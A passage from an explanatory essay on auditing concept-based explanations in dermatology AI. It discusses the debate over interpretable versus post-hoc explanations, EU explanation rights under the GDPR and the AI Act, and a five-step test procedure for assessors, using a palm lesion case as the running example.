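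For MedSAM, the second model explained about 85% of the variation in the concept scores. The audit can therefore predict how the scores respond to changes, but the concepts could still be wrong. For example, a detector that consistently mistook blood vessels for lesions could be just as predictable.

The audit checks each concept separately, so the detectors for lesions and vessels could both pass even if the system got the arrangement of these structures wrong. To test a relation, auditors would have to move one structure while keeping both visible.

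Research on systems that assess concepts one at a time has a similar gap. *ReCAP* (2026) notes that a detector can be reliable on average and still be wrong about a particular patient, perhaps because the image is poor or the disease looks unusual. According to the paper, no earlier method is known to measure or control whether the resulting sequence of concepts is correct. The paper also notes that diagnosis may depend on combinations of findings. In the palm case, every concept in the sequence could pass a check for correctness.

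### Should an explanation carry the decision?

Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on explanations added to an opaque model after training. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary of her objection, such methods usually leave users to work out why a highlighted region matters. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in that region may assume the model used it, when the model may have responded to something else there, such as a pen mark. Models designed to be interpretable avoid some of this guesswork.

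In the same account, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that thorough testing, including on data from outside the original setting, can establish whether a model is reliable without the problems that explanations introduce. The 2024 dermatology study gives their concern some support, since explanations increased trust without significantly improving accuracy.

Chanda and colleagues accept the need for thorough testing but argue that clinicians also need explanations they can check. A test on thousands of patients can show that a model is usually right, but not whether it has misread a particular lesion. An explanation that names and marks the ridge pattern at least gives the doctor something specific to check. The 2025 study suggests that such explanations can improve decisions slightly.

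The palm case shows that both remedies have limits. An interpretable model can display a wrong relation as clearly as a right one, so someone still has to check the relation. Testing only overall accuracy can miss the error if furrow lines are much more common than ridge lines.

On present evidence, explanations are useful as prompts for checking a diagnosis but too weak to justify one. *Measuring What Matters* suggests measuring how much more accurate a concept model is than an ordinary network after people have corrected the model's concepts. If the concept model is no more accurate, its users have put in effort without getting better answers. It could still be worth having for other reasons, such as giving patients grounds to challenge a decision.

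### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" mainly when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. It would often not cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes using a system's suggestion. Chanda and colleagues overstate the regulation when they write that it requires every decision based on an algorithm to be interpretable by its users.

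Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human makes the final decision. It applies when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

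The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so the patient in the palm case would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Under the original Act, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

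Neither law mentions relations between concepts. An explanation could still be legally inadequate if a wrong relation made it misstate a main element of the decision, but someone would first have to discover the error.

### A test sequence for an assessor

An assessor, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, could follow these steps. The examples refer to the palm case.

1. **Name the relations that matter.** Ask clinicians which relations would change the diagnosis if they were different. Apart from ridges and furrows, Chanda and colleagues' list includes whether pigment extends beyond a scar and whether dots lie at the edge of a lesion. Then check whether the system's explanations can express each relation. This can rule out systems whose vocabulary is too limited. For example, a system that can report "parallel lines" but not where they lie can't give an adequate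 explanation of this diagnosis.

2. **Fix the reference.** Have at least two experts record each relation without seeing the diagnosis or the system's output, and measure how often they agree. In the 2024 dermatology study, the annotators knew the diagnosis, which may have influenced the features they marked. Pairs of clinicians in that study had an average overlap of only 0.28 in the features they chose. Bogani and colleagues' two annotators initially agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but 74% of the email concepts. This step can rule out mistaking disagreement among experts for an error by the system. It can't show that the experts are right, so diagnoses should be confirmed in the laboratory where possible.

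3. **Run minimal pairs with controls.** Take an image with lines in the furrows and shift the lines sideways by half the distance between two furrows, so that they lie on the ridges. As a control, shift them by the full distance, so that they lie in the furrows again. The stated relation should change after the half shift but not after the full one. If it does, the assessor can rule out that the system is responding only to the amount of pigment or to signs of editing. Guessing would get both images of a pair right 25% of the time. Success on edited images doesn't show that the system relies on the relation in ordinary ones.

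4. **Probe and intervene.** Train a probe to read the relation from the system's activations, using patients who don't appear in its test set. If it succeeds, the assessor can rule out that the information is missing, though the system may not use it. Next, change the relation inside the system and see whether the diagnosis changes. Changing an unrelated concept provides a comparison. If only the relation matters, the assessor can rule out that the explanation is merely decorative. Finally, correct "lines on ridges" and check what happens to "lines in furrows". If nothing happens, users need a warning that they must correct both.

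5. **Retest under changed correlations.** Test the system on patients from another hospital, and report the results separately for lesions that break the usual pattern. A system that always reports furrow lines would be right 95% of the time at the first hospital and wrong about every lesion with ridge lines. Testing those lesions separately can rule out that the system depends entirely on the usual pattern, but only if there are enough of them. If the system makes no mistakes on 60 such lesions, the assessor can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar lesions is below about 5%. With only five lesions, a perfect score would still be compatible with an error rate of 45%.
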